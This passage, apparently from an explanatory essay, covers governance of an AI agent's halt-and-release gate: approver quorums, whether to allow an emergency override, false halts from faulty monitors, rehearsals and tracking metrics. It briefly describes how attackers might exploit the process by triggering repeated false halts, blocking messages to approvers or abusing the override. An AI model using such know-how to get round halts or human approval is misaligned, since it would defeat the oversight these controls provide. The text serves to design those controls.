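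The condition matters most when the approvers disagree with the operations team. On Saturday at 15:20, the billing manager refused to approve the release because of the unexplained second connection. Suppose news of the attack arrives at 16:00, and she and two other approvers answer the company's calls but decline to sign. The override must stay locked, even if the operations team thinks they are wrong. The company must make a real effort to reach people before treating them as absent, as with the lockout exception for an absent worker. Somebody outside the operations team should make the calls, and the log should list every attempt.

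Regulators made a looser exception for the Therac-25. In February 1987, the FDA told AECL to recommend that clinics stop routine treatment with the machine. It allowed AECL to add that clinics could still treat, with extreme caution, a patient whose need outweighed the risk. Without such an exception, some patients might have missed treatment they urgently needed. But the exception let each clinic judge the need for its own machine. An override for the agent should leave that judgment to people who don't depend on the agent.

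### The case for having no override

An override gives an attacker a second way to restart the system. Its effect can be estimated from the earlier figures for the approvers, an 80% chance that each key holder is reachable and a 2% chance that each key is stolen.

| Arrangement | Chance that nobody can authorise a release | Chance that a thief has enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five approvers, no override | 5.8% | 0.008% |
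| Three of five, plus an override needing two of three | 0.6% | 0.13% |
| Three of seven approvers, no override | 0.5% | 0.03% |

The override makes it about ten times less likely that nobody can authorise a release, but about 16 times more likely that a thief can. Adding two approvers is slightly better on the first measure and much better on the second, so a company worried only about unreachable approvers should add more of them. The comparison somewhat overstates the override's disadvantage, because a thief who used it would get ten servers for four hours instead of everything in a normal release.

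A rule with no override is also easier to defend under pressure, because nobody can argue that tonight is the exception. The company has to prepare a manual alternative instead, which is useful anyway. If an update takes 40 minutes by hand, three engineers can finish the ten servers in 2 hours 40 minutes. Collecting the signatures for an override could take half that time. For the 40-server agent, having no override seems the better choice.

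The agent that dispatches ambulances should have an override, because a delay of nearly three hours could kill people. Human dispatchers should still take over first wherever they can. An override also helps when extra approvers wouldn't, such as when a decision can't wait for the full file or a network failure cuts off every approver at once. Without an official way to release a system they badly need, people might disable the gate in an emergency, which could give the agent more access than any override would, with no expiry and perhaps no record.

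### False halts

Halting is deliberately easy, so someone may halt the agent for the wrong reasons. The release after the 02:10 halt took about five and a half days. A person who caused one false halt a week and forced a similar investigation each time would keep the agent off nearly four-fifths of the time.

An attacker who triggers repeated halts may only want to deny service. A more patient one might want the company to tire of investigating and start using the override, or reduce the number of signatures it requires. The attacker could also block messages to the approvers to make them seem unreachable, so the company should try at least two separate means of contact. Records of such an attack might show several halts from the same source, each followed quickly by an override request.

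False halts also happen without an attacker. *ARC-2* says false readings can come from faulty sensors and badly calibrated evaluators as well as hostile inputs, and that at least one becomes almost certain over time. If each reading has a 0.1% chance of being false, the chance of at least one false reading is 63% after 1,000 readings and over 99% after 5,000.

The company can respond to false halts by requiring automatic halt signals to carry a digital signature from the monitor that sent them. A signal with a bad signature should still halt the agent, but it should also alert the security team. The company shouldn't make the agent harder to halt, because that would also delay real halts. Engineers can shorten the investigation by preparing for the most common false alarms. If the monitor reports that the agent used a billing credential, for example, the database's own log should show whether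 anyone logged in.

A short investigation still has to end with three signatures, and it needs positive evidence that the trigger was false. Failing to find a fault isn't enough, as the clinic in Tyler discovered. If the database log is complete and shows no login at 02:10, the approvers can reasonably conclude that the monitor was wrong. If the log has a gap then, they need the full investigation.

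### Rehearsals and measures

In ten years of ceremonies, ICANN had always solved any problems the same day. It had considered that it might have to drill a safe, but Davies says some of the 2020 scenarios had been only hypothetical until then. A trial on a spare safe might have shown how the safe's materials would affect the lock.

Twice a year, the company could halt a harmless test program and release it through the full process, including the spare gate. It should call the approvers at an unexpected hour and sometimes leave two of them out so that the alternates have to sign. The test tokens need a halt identifier that the real gate rejects. Staff should also test the controls by having an administrator try to add an approver alone, an engineer try to use maintenance mode on a working server, and a key holder submit an expired override. Each attempt should fail and appear in the log.

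Some rehearsal files should contain a serious flaw, such as a missing network record, so that the right answer is to refuse. If every rehearsal ends in a release, people learn to approve. ICANN's staff debrief the participants after each ceremony, and the company should do the same, particularly when approvers missed the flaw.

The company can also track a few figures over time, though each of them can mislead.

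| Measure | What it might reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate: share of releases that use the override | Whether the exception is becoming routine | A low rate may mean that people have found an unofficial route, or that normal approval has become too easy |
| Refusal rate: share of requests that the approvers refuse | Whether they ever say no | A low rate may reflect good files, and a team can keep it low by withdrawing requests before the vote |
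| Time from halt to release | Whether the process is too slow for the people who need the system | A fast release may follow a poor investigation, and the average leaves out systems that are still off |
| Share of halts judged false | Whether the monitor needs repair | The judges may want the system back, or may have missed a real fault |
| Time to reach three approvers in a rehearsal | Whether a quorum is available | Approvers who know the date will keep their phones nearby |
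| Share of planted flaws that approvers find | Whether they read the file | They may learn to recognise the kind of flaw the company plants |

Targets can make these problems worse. If the operations manager's bonus depends on a short time to release, she has a reason to submit the file early and press the approvers for an answer. If the company sets a minimum refusal rate, approvers may meet it by refusing sound requests.

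Suppose nine halted systems are each released after one day and a tenth is still off after 60 days. The average time to release is one day, because it counts only the systems that have been released. The company should separately report which systems are still off and how long each has been waiting.

Most companies will also have too few halts to estimate rates precisely. If none of ten releases used the override, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, by the same formula as for the replays. With numbers this small, the outside reviewer will learn more from reading all ten files than from the rate.
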